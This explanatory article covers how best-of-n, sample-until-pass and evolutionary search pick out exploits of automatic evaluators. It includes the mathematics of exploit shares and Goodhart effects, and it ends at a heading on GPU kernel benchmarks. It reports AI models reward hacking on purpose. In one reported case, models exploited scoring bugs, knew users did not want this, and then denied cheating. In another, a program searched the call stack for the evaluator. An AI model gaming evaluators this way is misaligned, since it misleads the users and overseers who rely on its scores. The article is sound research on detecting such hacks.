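# Heavy sampling that finds loopholes in automatic evaluators instead of real solutions

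## How sampling with an automatic evaluator works and how it goes wrong

Many AI systems try to solve a problem by generating many possible answers and keeping those that pass an automatic check. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and tests each of a language model's attempts on three lists: (3, 1, 2), (5, 4) and (8, 8, 1). One attempt compares its input with those three lists, returns a stored answer if it finds a match, and otherwise returns the input unchanged. It passes all three tests without sorting anything. It would return (9, 7) unchanged, but no test contains that list, so the programmer keeps the function without detecting the error.

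The programmer's tests are an *evaluator*, an automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a *candidate* (one output of the model). The *harness* is the code around the evaluator that runs the candidate, feeds it inputs, measures it and records the score. A candidate that passes without solving the intended task is a *false positive*. If it scores well because of a specific gap in the evaluator or harness, it is also an *exploit*, whether or not the model intended it. The function with the stored answers is an exploit, as were some of the speedups for graphics-processor programs that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025.

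### Generate, evaluate, select

A generator, now usually a language model, writes a candidate, the harness runs it, the evaluator returns a verdict or a score, and a selection rule determines what to keep. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) has a small geometric example in which the model writes a function that proposes centres for circles. The harness throws out malformed output, computes the radius r that the centres allow, and returns r as the score, sometimes minus a small penalty for numerical instability. Selection depends only on this score, so it makes no difference whether the function contains a hard-coded pattern or runs a randomised search.

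Under *sampling until a pass*, the system draws candidates one at a time and returns the first that the evaluator accepts, so the evaluator only has to give a yes or a no. *Best-of-n* draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, draw a similar distinction between verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate independently, and ranking, which compares candidates with one another. When the system stops at the first pass, an exploit is returned only if it appears before any genuine solution. In best-of-n, an exploit can appear last and still be returned if it has the highest score, and a broken measurement can produce scores that no genuine solution will reach.

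*Evolutionary search* also shows high-scoring candidates to the model again so that it can vary and combine them. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses this method, starts from a few simple programs. The language model rewrites some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the results, and the higher-scoring new programs become the starting point for the next round (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*).

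The details of parent selection matter a good deal for what follows from a faulty score. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, give the exact rule for FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. FunSearch keeps several separate populations, or islands. Within an island it groups together programs that have identical scores on every input, and picks group *i*, with score $s_i$, with probability

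$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where *T* is a temperature that falls as programs accumulate and then resets. It follows that FunSearch picks a group whose score is *d* higher $e^{d/T}$ times as often. A lead of five temperature units means about 148 times as often. Every four hours the system also clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from the top program of a surviving island. For genuine programs this is a sensible way to spread good ideas. An exploit with an inflated score would spread by the same route. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes that danger: one hack dominates parent selection, its strategy takes over the population, and the rest of the search becomes close to meaningless.

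*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling, though simpler, can often match evolutionary search while processing a fraction of the text.

People accept this waste because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A model that gets a problem right once in a thousand tries is useless if someone has to read all thousand. With a reliable automatic check, three thousand independent tries give about a 95% chance of at least one right answer, which the check then picks out. The same arithmetic applies to rare exploits. FunSearch drew around a million samples for its results. Its most difficult result was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, larger than any previously known, and only four of 140 runs found it. The other 136 runs used computing time but did no other harm, since a computer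 can check 512 points directly.

Repeated sampling brings a similar gain in software. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled repeatedly from the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. The share of issues solved, meaning that the benchmark's tests passed, rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, against 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Stroebl and colleagues point out that extra attempts are harmless with a proof checker, which they treat as an evaluator without false positives, but that a bigger sampling budget gives no way to tell true passes from false ones when the evaluator is a set of unit tests.

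### Where the gaps are

The fault can sit in the tests, in the harness, or in the task itself.

The sorting example went wrong because its tests covered too little, and it has a close real counterpart. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, on a buggy sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers that could be out of order.

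A candidate may also influence the harness or produce something the harness evaluates incorrectly. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the user's evaluation function, but a mathematician told Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026) that the search had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Unchanged evaluation code could still give a wrong result because the candidate had defined how the list behaved.

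*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a more elaborate case from a cloud-scheduling task called CloudCast. A program written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the call stack, the record of which functions are currently running, for names such as "eval" and "runner". It then tried to use those functions to score its own options before choosing one. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, while the exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This cutoff works only if the limit of genuine scores is already known, because it would also discard a real breakthrough that scored above 0.015.

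Finally, the task may be stated wrongly, in which case even a good evaluator measures the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved design for an optical system that met every formal specification and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but had one lens more than 20 metres thick. The mathematical equivalent is *misformalisation*, where a formal statement differs in meaning from the original problem. A proof checker can accept a correct proof of such a statement, so even Stroebl and colleagues' ideal evaluator would not prevent this error.

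These faults need different repairs. Extra tests help with thin coverage but do little about a harness that candidates can access, and isolating the harness would not have helped with the lens. *AgentDiscover* (2026) found that several evaluators from earlier research on automated discovery allowed reward hacking, and had to correct them before using them. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacks a frequent failure in the more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments that 11 mathematicians ran over three months, though they give no rate. One participant said that often, on thinking a run "was doing well, it was cheating". The study's interface included a second AI agent that looked for known loopholes before each run. It caught many common ones, but others still emerged during the search.

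### Accidents, blind exploits and deliberate hacks

False positives can arise in different ways, most simply by accident. For example, a model tries to write a correct sorting function but mishandles negative numbers, and the function passes because none of the tests include them.

In a blind exploit, by contrast, the search settles on a specific loophole, but nothing in the generator represents the evaluator or its weakness. GenProg found loopholes because they were easy to reach. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) cites a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues, in which the vast majority of patches from GenProg and two similar systems avoided bugs simply by deleting functionality. *ARJA* (2017), reviewing earlier work, describes correct patches as sparse in the space of possible edits and test-passing ones as relatively abundant. In one experiment it cites, three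 repair systems found test-passing patches for 47 bugs, and manual inspection confirmed correct repairs for nine.

Better search can reach loopholes that weaker search misses. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, describes an agent trained to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon of the game NetHack. The reward function recorded success in 40% of games, an unprecedented rate, even though the agent had not left the first level. The agent ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change appearance at random, and the reward function recorded a success when one of them looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The agent's developers suspected that their algorithm found it by exploring more deeply, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

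In a deliberate hack, the model understands both the evaluator and what the user wants, and pursues the score anyway. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to reach impossibly high scores. The models showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. The CloudCast program was probably a deliberate hack too, because it searched the call stack for the evaluator, which is hard to do by mistake.

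Sampling turns up all of these because it selects candidates by score, and the score doesn't show how a candidate was produced. For the same reason, results alone often can't distinguish them afterwards. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, sorts submissions by whether they pass the visible tests and the *held-out tests*, which the model cannot see. A hack would be expected to pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones, but so would an honest bug that the visible tests miss. In three cases, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passed both sets with a shortcut that fell short of a general solution, because the test cases were poorly distributed. In three others, it stored so few of the expected answers that it failed even the visible tests. A system that samples until a candidate passes would discard those last three attempts, so a count of its accepted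 answers would miss them.

Reasoning traces give some evidence of whether a model hacked intentionally. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) treats two observations as signs of intent: models acknowledge a game's rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and a model that hacks once almost always hacks again in the same run. The second is weaker evidence, since a model that had misunderstood a rule would also keep breaking it. Traces also don't always reveal hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit hacking, which is visible in the written reasoning, from implicit hacking, where the reasoning looks legitimate and hides what the model did.

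The wording of the prompt can also matter a great deal. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess with a strong chess engine within reach. When the prompt described a test of "your ability", the model used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it in its final output. After Hoang changed the phrase to "your own reasoning", it used the engine in one game out of ten. The experiment is small, but the drop is large and supports Hoang's view that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking a stated one. Brendan Long objected in a comment that a system that needs such exact wording is dangerous anyway, because in practice users have to know beforehand that it will do what they intend.

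Sources also disagree about what counts as *reward hacking*. In its broad sense, the term means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes reserving the term for training that reinforces unwanted behaviour through a flawed reward, and using "task gaming" when a model cheats on a task in its prompt. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) instead classifies by the act. Copying expected outputs from a test file counts whatever the result, but a questionable shortcut does not count if there is no sign that it was aimed at the tests. A definition limited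 to training fits sampling badly. FunSearch, for instance, never retrains its model and optimises only through selection.

Search algorithms were exploiting loopholes in automatic evaluators long before language models. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, many of them about such loopholes. In 1994 Karl Sims scored virtual creatures by their average speed over the ground, hoping for new ways of walking, and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake landing aircraft gently. The search found forces so large that the number overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfect landing. Charles Ofria tested each mutant digital organism in isolation so that he could remove any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and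 stop reproducing. Random mutation and selection were enough to produce this behaviour, which would look like deliberate deceit in a language model. Researchers could usually fix the loopholes, though not always at the first attempt. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the algorithm put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

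## Why more samples can mean more exploits

Suppose that each sample from a model solves a given problem with probability *c* and is an exploit with probability *e*. The samples are independent, and the evaluator accepts correct solutions and exploits and rejects everything else. (Accidental false positives can count towards *e* too, since the arithmetic is the same.) All *n* samples avoid the exploit with probability $(1-e)^n$, so the chance of drawing at least one exploit is

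$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

With *e* = 0.001, the chance of drawing at least one exploit is about 1% for 10 samples, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. For any *e* above zero, it approaches certainty as the number of samples grows. Whether the system then returns an exploit to the user also depends on the selection rule.

### Sampling until a pass on one problem

A system that stops at the first pass returns an exploit on draw *k* if the evaluator rejects the first *k* − 1 candidates and the next one is an exploit. This has probability $(1-c-e)^{k-1}e$. Adding up over a budget of *n* draws gives

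$$\frac{e}{c+e}\left[1-(1-c-e)^n\right].$$

The sum for correct solutions is the same with *c* on top instead of *e*. The bracket is the chance that anything passes within *n* draws, and it cancels out of the ratio. So the *exploit share*, the fraction of accepted answers that are exploits, is

$$\frac{e}{c+e}$$

whatever *n* is. With *c* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.001 it is 0.2%, for a budget of one sample or of a million. The exploits that a longer run would have drawn do no damage, because the system has already stopped. A bigger budget only makes it likelier that the system returns something.

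The remaining fraction, *c*/(*c* + *e*), is the probability that a candidate is correct given that it passed. If an empty result counts as a failure, accuracy rises towards this number as *n* grows but never exceeds it. Because the samples are independent, the evaluator's verdicts on other candidates don't change the probability that a particular accepted candidate is correct. Any rule that picks an accepted candidate from the verdicts alone, including stopping at the first pass, is therefore right with probability exactly *c*/(*c* + *e*). To do better, a system needs other information, such as a second evaluator or agreement among the answers.

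It helps to separate the model's part in this from the evaluator's. Let π be the model's accuracy on a single sample, *T* the fraction of correct answers that the evaluator accepts and *F* the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts. Then *c* = π*T*, the false positives have probability (1 − π)*F*, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

An evaluator that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones limits how accurate the accepted answers can be, however many samples are drawn. The limit is 69% for a model that is right one time in ten and 17% for a model that is right one time in a hundred. To raise it to 99%, the evaluator could accept only about one in 890 of the better model's wrong answers and one in 9,800 of the worse model's. Heavy sampling is most attractive when correct answers are rare, which is also when the evaluator has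 to be most reliable.

Stroebl and colleagues conclude that a cheap, weak model cannot catch up with a strong one by sampling more if the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt exceeds the weak model's accuracy among answers that pass the evaluator. In the example, a model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt beats the one with the 69% ceiling, no matter how many samples the weaker model generates. They also found such gaps on programming benchmarks.

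### Hard problems

The share of exploits stays constant for a single problem, but it can rise across a set of problems because extra samples change which problems have an accepted answer.

Suppose half the problems are easy, with *c* = 0.5, and the model cannot solve the other half, so *c* = 0. In both halves, *e* = 0.001. The system samples each problem until a sample passes or the budget runs out.

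| Samples per problem | Easy problems with an accepted answer | Hard problems with an accepted answer | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 38.9% |

Every accepted answer on a hard problem is an exploit, and with an unlimited budget exploits would settle at about 50% of accepted answers. Going from one sample to ten raises the fraction of all problems with a correct answer from 25% to 49.85%, and all further sampling adds only about 0.05 percentage points. But the fraction of problems with an accepted answer keeps rising, from 50% at ten samples to 82% at a thousand, so someone who sees only the evaluator's verdicts would mistake this for progress.

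In general, if problem *i* has probabilities $c_i$ and $e_i$, the exploit share over the whole set is a weighted average of the single-problem shares $e_i/(c_i+e_i)$, with weights

$$w_i(n)=1-(1-c_i-e_i)^n.$$

At *n* = 1 the weights are the pass rates, so easy problems dominate. As *n* grows, every weight approaches 1 and hard problems count as much as easy ones. The share of exploits rises if exploits make up a larger part of the passes on problems with low pass rates. This is natural to expect, because a loophole in a test suite usually stays open when the problem gets harder.

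More samples can also lower the exploit share. Suppose half the problems have no reachable solution but have a loophole that half of all samples use, while the other half have no loophole and *c* = 0.01. The exploit share is then 98% with one sample per problem and 50% with a thousand, because the extra samples find genuine solutions that a single sample usually misses.

Stroebl and colleagues were at first surprised by the rise in their own data, since each sample is independent of the ones before it. They explain it with a model in which tasks are either easy or hard, so each rejected attempt makes it more likely that the task is hard. They fitted the model to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. In the fit, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests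 accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, one rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and two raise it to 97%. On hard tasks 63% of accepted programs are wrong, compared with 4% on easy ones. The share of accepted programs that are wrong therefore rises from 16% with one sample to 28% with an unlimited budget. This rise is much smaller than the one in the table, mainly because the tests are so weak that the share is already high with one sample.

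If false positives do harm, there is a best number of samples even when computing is free. In the half-and-half example, the best number is nine per problem if an exploit does as much harm as a correct answer does good, and six if it does ten times as much. Stroebl and colleagues get three or fewer from their fitted model when the harm is between 0.7 and 2 times the benefit of a correct answer.

### Exploits with the highest score

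If an exploit outscores every real solution, as the CloudCast exploits did, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the samples. The chance of returning an exploit on a given problem is then $1-(1-e)^n$, where *e* is the chance that any one sample is an exploit. With *e* = 0.001, that is 1% at *n* = 10 and 63% at *n* = 1,000.

The probability *c* has dropped out. A better model doesn't reduce the exploit share unless it also produces fewer exploits. The system returns a correct answer only if it draws at least one correct answer and no exploit, which has probability

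$$(1-e)^n-(1-c-e)^n.$$

With *c* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.001, accuracy is 50% with one sample, peaks at 98.9% with nine, and falls to 37% with a thousand. Stopping at the first sample that passes would give 99.8% on the same problem.

The damage depends on how the evaluator ranks exploits against real solutions. If they tie and the system breaks ties at random, the share of returned answers that are exploits goes back to *e*/(*c* + *e*) for large enough *n*, as with sampling until a pass. If exploits score below every real solution, the system returns one only when it has drawn no real solution, so more sampling lowers the chance of returning an exploit, from 0.1% at one sample to 0.002% at ten.

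In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) turn this dependence on rank into a general theory. They use the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, a standard way to describe a classifier's errors. The evaluator accepts every candidate that scores at or above a threshold. As the threshold falls from the highest score, the curve plots the fraction *T* of correct answers accepted against the fraction *F* of wrong answers accepted. A perfect evaluator's curve goes straight up before it moves right, while random scores give the diagonal.

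On a given problem, they prove, the evaluator affects accuracy only through this curve. For best-of-n the accuracy is

$$1-(1-\pi)\,n\int_0^1\psi(F)^{n-1}\,dF,\qquad \psi(F)=(1-\pi)(1-F)+\pi\,(1-T(F)).$$

Here ψ(*F*) is the chance that one sample scores below the threshold for *F*. The integral, with the factors in front of it, adds up the ways a wrong answer can beat the other *n* − 1 candidates. For an exploit that outranks everything, the curve starts with a flat stretch because the strictest thresholds admit only wrong answers. Putting that curve into the formula gives $(1-e)^n-(1-c-e)^n$ again.

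With very many samples, only the start of the curve matters. If the curve leaves the origin with slope *s*, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-\pi)}.$$

The slope is how common the very highest scores are among correct answers, divided by how common they are among wrong ones. For a model that is right 10% of the time, a slope of 9 gives a limiting accuracy of 50%, and a slope of 100 gives 92%. In the case of the top-scoring exploit, the slope is zero and so is the limit. If some correct answers score above all wrong ones, the limit is 100%. Sampling until a candidate clears a threshold approaches the same limit as the threshold becomes stricter, because the limit is the accuracy ceiling computed for the top scores alone.

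Dorner and colleagues also prove that more samples never make best-of-n less accurate if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. This requires that a higher score never make a candidate less likely to be correct. Under the same condition, sampling against a threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples, though any difference disappears as that number approaches infinity.

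The most troublesome result is that an evaluator's accuracy with few samples may not predict its accuracy with many. If its accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as samples increase, then for any number of samples and any margin of error, there are other evaluators that match its accuracy within that margin up to that number and afterwards go to 0% or to 100%. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample has a similar effect. It turns up in only 0.01% of trial runs with 100 samples, so a short trial can't rule it out, but it turns up in practically every run with ten million.

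Dorner and colleagues found a mild version of this effect when they used language models to score answers to school mathematics questions. On one question, best-of-n did almost equally well with the different scoring models up to three samples, and then their results diverged. ROC curves estimated from 1,000 scored answers closely predicted the accuracies. However, the theory needs those scored answers, and it treats one problem at a time, so it leaves out the additional effect of hard problems.

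### Errors in a continuous score

The examples so far treat answers as right or wrong, but many evaluators return a number with some error for every candidate. Let the score be *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the candidate's true value and *X* is the evaluator's error, and suppose both are standard normal and independent. On average, true value and error then contribute equally to a score, so a candidate with score *u* has an expected true value of *u*/2. When the highest-scoring of *n* candidates is selected, half the average gain in score is therefore error, whatever the value of *n*. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. For 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29.

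The evaluator overstates the gain, but more sampling still helps, since the true value more than doubles between 10 and 1,000 samples. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove that for normally distributed errors, the fraction of the gain due to error is Var(*X*)/(Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)). If such errors were the only problem, true value could never fall as the score rises.

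The researchers studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Since human labels are expensive, a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judge, and smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its choices. The researchers then drew *n* answers, picked the one that the small model scored highest, and checked how the large model scored it. As *n* increased, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, which they call *overoptimisation*.

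They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's ordinary output. For best-of-n this has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by score, with *u* between 0 and 1 for an answer's position. If there are no ties, the winner's position has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over winners, and the average of log *u* is −1/*n*, so

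$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\left(-\tfrac1n\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With natural logarithms this is 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. It grows very slowly, which is why the benefits and harms of best-of-n often take a large increase in *n* to show. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the change in the large model's score follows

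$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d).$$

They chose this form from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the best *n* were 100, for example, the formula predicts that the gain would return to zero at about five million samples. The decline is much more gradual than with an exploit that always wins. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. A larger answer-writing model gained less from selection, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

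Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the range where the reward model was accurate. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length stops helping. They also warn that the models they studied were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, so the curve might not hold for more capable models.

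#### Heavy tails

Later work explains when errors of this kind overwhelm the true value. This depends largely on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, so a very large total usually comes from one enormous term rather than several large ones.

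Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider candidates whose score exceeds a threshold *t*, with *V* and *X* independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[V\mid V+X\ge t]=E[V].$$

If the evaluator's error has a heavy enough tail, the candidates with the highest scores are, on average, no better than a random sample, because an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error on an ordinary candidate. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential, as a normal error's is, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the score rises.

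The theorem is about thresholds, but it also applies to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw that happened to exceed it, and the runner-up's score rises with *n*. As a crude example, suppose the true value is standard normal and the error is zero except for one candidate in a thousand, where it is huge. The winner's average true value is 1.52 for 10 samples, 2.27 for 100, 1.19 for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000. The average eventually falls because a candidate with a huge error, like the top-scoring exploit, wins whenever one is sampled.

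El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the error's tail is critical. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimising a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. It also matters whether the error is independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors. Selecting for high scores then drives the true value towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the independent case would lead one to expect. Programs can easily have this kind of dependence, since skipping half the work makes a program both less valuable and faster.

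Real evaluators probably differ in whether their scores have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and the other on both such sequences and 16,000 outputs of a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set of random sequences gave ambiguous results. They also used an optimiser to search for inputs with extreme scores, but those it found were so improbable, and scored so little higher, that selecting for them would barely be worthwhile. These results are reassuring about those reward models but less relevant to a script that divides an old running time by a new one, because a candidate that interferes with the clock can make the ratio almost arbitrarily large.

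Rescaling the score doesn't solve this for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the candidates. Compressing all scores into a range from 0 to 1 technically removes the heavy tail but leaves that order unchanged. A cap that turns the highest scores into ties does change the choice, but it still leaves the exploits tied with the best genuine candidates.

#### How far selection can go

An evaluator can also be very accurate on average and still fail when it is used to pick the best of many samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure an evaluator's quality by its mean squared error on the model's ordinary outputs. An evaluator that gives the full score of 1 to a worthless exploit once in a thousand samples, and is otherwise perfect, has a mean squared error of only 0.001. But if exploits outrank real solutions, the best of 1,000 samples is an exploit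 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can degrade once *n* passes a critical threshold, and that no method can avoid some loss when the evaluator is imperfect and the model rarely produces good answers. They also give an algorithm whose guarantee does not weaken as *n* grows. It avoids relying too heavily on rare high scores, so its gains level off where those of best-of-n decline.

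If the true reward keeps falling once it starts to decline, one can look for the peak and stop there. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as *n* grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In their experiments with trained reward models, some runs showed the rise and fall, while in others the reward model conflicted with the true reward from the start.

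The theorem is too broad as they state it, for any bounded true reward. Suppose candidates are good if their scores fall between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.001%, and are worthless otherwise. Best-of-n returns a good candidate 9% of the time with one sample, 70% with 20, 1% with 1,000 and almost always with a million, so the true reward rises, falls and rises again. A single turning point does follow if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That assumption may often be fair, but Dorner and colleagues' result on prediction shows that a user can't confirm it from a short run.

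For reward models, the amount of training data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of an answer as picking from normally distributed true rewards with only *M* pairwise comparisons to go on. If σ is the spread of the rewards, *K* the allowed KL divergence and *p* the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, the expected true gain is at most

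$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term in the minimum is the strength of selection, and the second is the information in the data. For best-of-n, *K* is about log *n* − 1, so the bound stops rising at roughly *n* = 5*pM*. With 100,000 comparisons and *p* = 0.01, that is about 5,400 samples. Selecting from more samples than this can't be expected to help, although the bound alone doesn't show that it will hurt. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

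*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports the same effect in models that control robots, where selection increasingly favours actions whose predicted scores are too high as *n* grows.

### Feedback

None of this requires the model to see its earlier attempts. In evolutionary search, the model does see them, and *e* is no longer fixed because later samples can copy an exploit that scored well.

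FunSearch's selection rule, described above, illustrates how large this effect can be. Suppose the pool holds 99 groups of genuine programs with equal scores, and an exploit appears that outscores them by five times the temperature. The system then picks the exploit as the parent about 60% of the time. If half of the programs written from it keep the loophole, the chance that a new sample is an exploit rises from 0.1% to about 30%. On average, 1,000 independent samples would contain one exploit. With this feedback, the average is about 110, including the 37% of runs in which no exploit appears.

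Copying doesn't make the first exploit more likely. If the exploit already outscores everything else, best-of-n would have returned it too. In that case, the extra harm from copying is to the rest of the run. If someone later finds and deletes the exploit, there may be few good programs left to fall back on, whereas independent sampling would leave the other 999 candidates unaffected.

A search that uses feedback can also build exploits that independent sampling would hardly ever find. If a loophole needs two unusual changes to a program, each with a probability of one in a thousand, a single sample makes both with a probability of one in a million, so 1,000 independent samples have a 0.1% chance of finding the exploit. But if the first change alone raises the score by the five temperature units in the previous example, the search keeps it and builds on it, and the chance of reaching the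 complete exploit within 1,000 samples rises to about 18%. Evolutionary search finds difficult genuine solutions in the same way, so this risk is hard to separate from the method's benefits.

These figures depend on how often the model is assumed to copy a loophole, and real rates will vary. A model might detect an exploit in its examples and not copy it. Keeping populations separate would also slow the spread, at least until a restart copies the exploit from one population to another.

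### When more sampling is harmless

Sampling until a pass is safe if the evaluator has no false positives for the intended task, so that *e* is exactly zero. If *e* is above zero, sampling is still safe when the model produces correct solutions much more often than exploits on every problem. The exploit share over a set of problems is an average of the single-problem shares, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If correct solutions are at least 99 times as common as exploits on every problem, the share stays at or below 1% for any budget. This condition fails if the set includes problems that the model can exploit but can't solve. A user who doesn't know which problems those are can reduce the number of exploits accepted by setting a modest budget and leaving problems unsolved if no sample passes within it.

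In best-of-n, drawing more samples can't lower the winner's expected true value if the average true value of candidates never falls as their score rises, because extra samples can only push the winning score up. Independent normal errors satisfy this condition, and for right-or-wrong answers it amounts to a concave ROC curve. The condition has to hold even among the highest scores, where there are the fewest examples to check. In evolutionary search, it has to hold in every round for the programs produced so far, not just for the model's first attempts.

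If none of this holds, a small enough *e* still makes exploits unlikely, because the chance of drawing any in *n* samples is at most *n* times *e*. For a run of a million samples to have less than a 1% chance of containing an exploit, *e* must be below about one in 100 million. Confirming this by inspecting samples is impractical. By the statistical "rule of three", finding no exploit in *m* samples shows with 95% confidence only that *e* is below about 3/*m*, so someone would have to examine 300 million samples and find no exploits.

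## The AI CUDA Engineer and other false GPU speedups

GPU programs are well suited to heavy sampling because a computer can check each candidate's output and measure its running time without human help. But selecting for speed is risky, because a program that skips the work finishes sooner than any program that does it. If a gap in the correctness check lets such a program pass, it gets the top score.

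### How KernelBench scores a GPU kernel

A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), usually as thousands of parallel threads that each handle a small piece of the data. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, includes kernels for common operations such as multiplying two matrices. A custom kernel can be faster, often because it combines several operations and so avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

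KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford University, measures how well language models write GPU kernels. Researchers mostly use 250 of its tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole neural networks. Each task has a reference, which is an ordinary PyTorch program. The harness gives the reference and the candidate the same random inputs, and accepts the candidate if its outputs match the reference's to within 0.01. It then times both programs and computes

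$$\text{speedup}=\frac{\text{running time of the reference}}{\text{running time of the candidate}}.$$

A speedup of 2x means that the candidate takes half as long as the reference, and 0.5x means that it takes twice as long.

### Sakana AI's system and its claims

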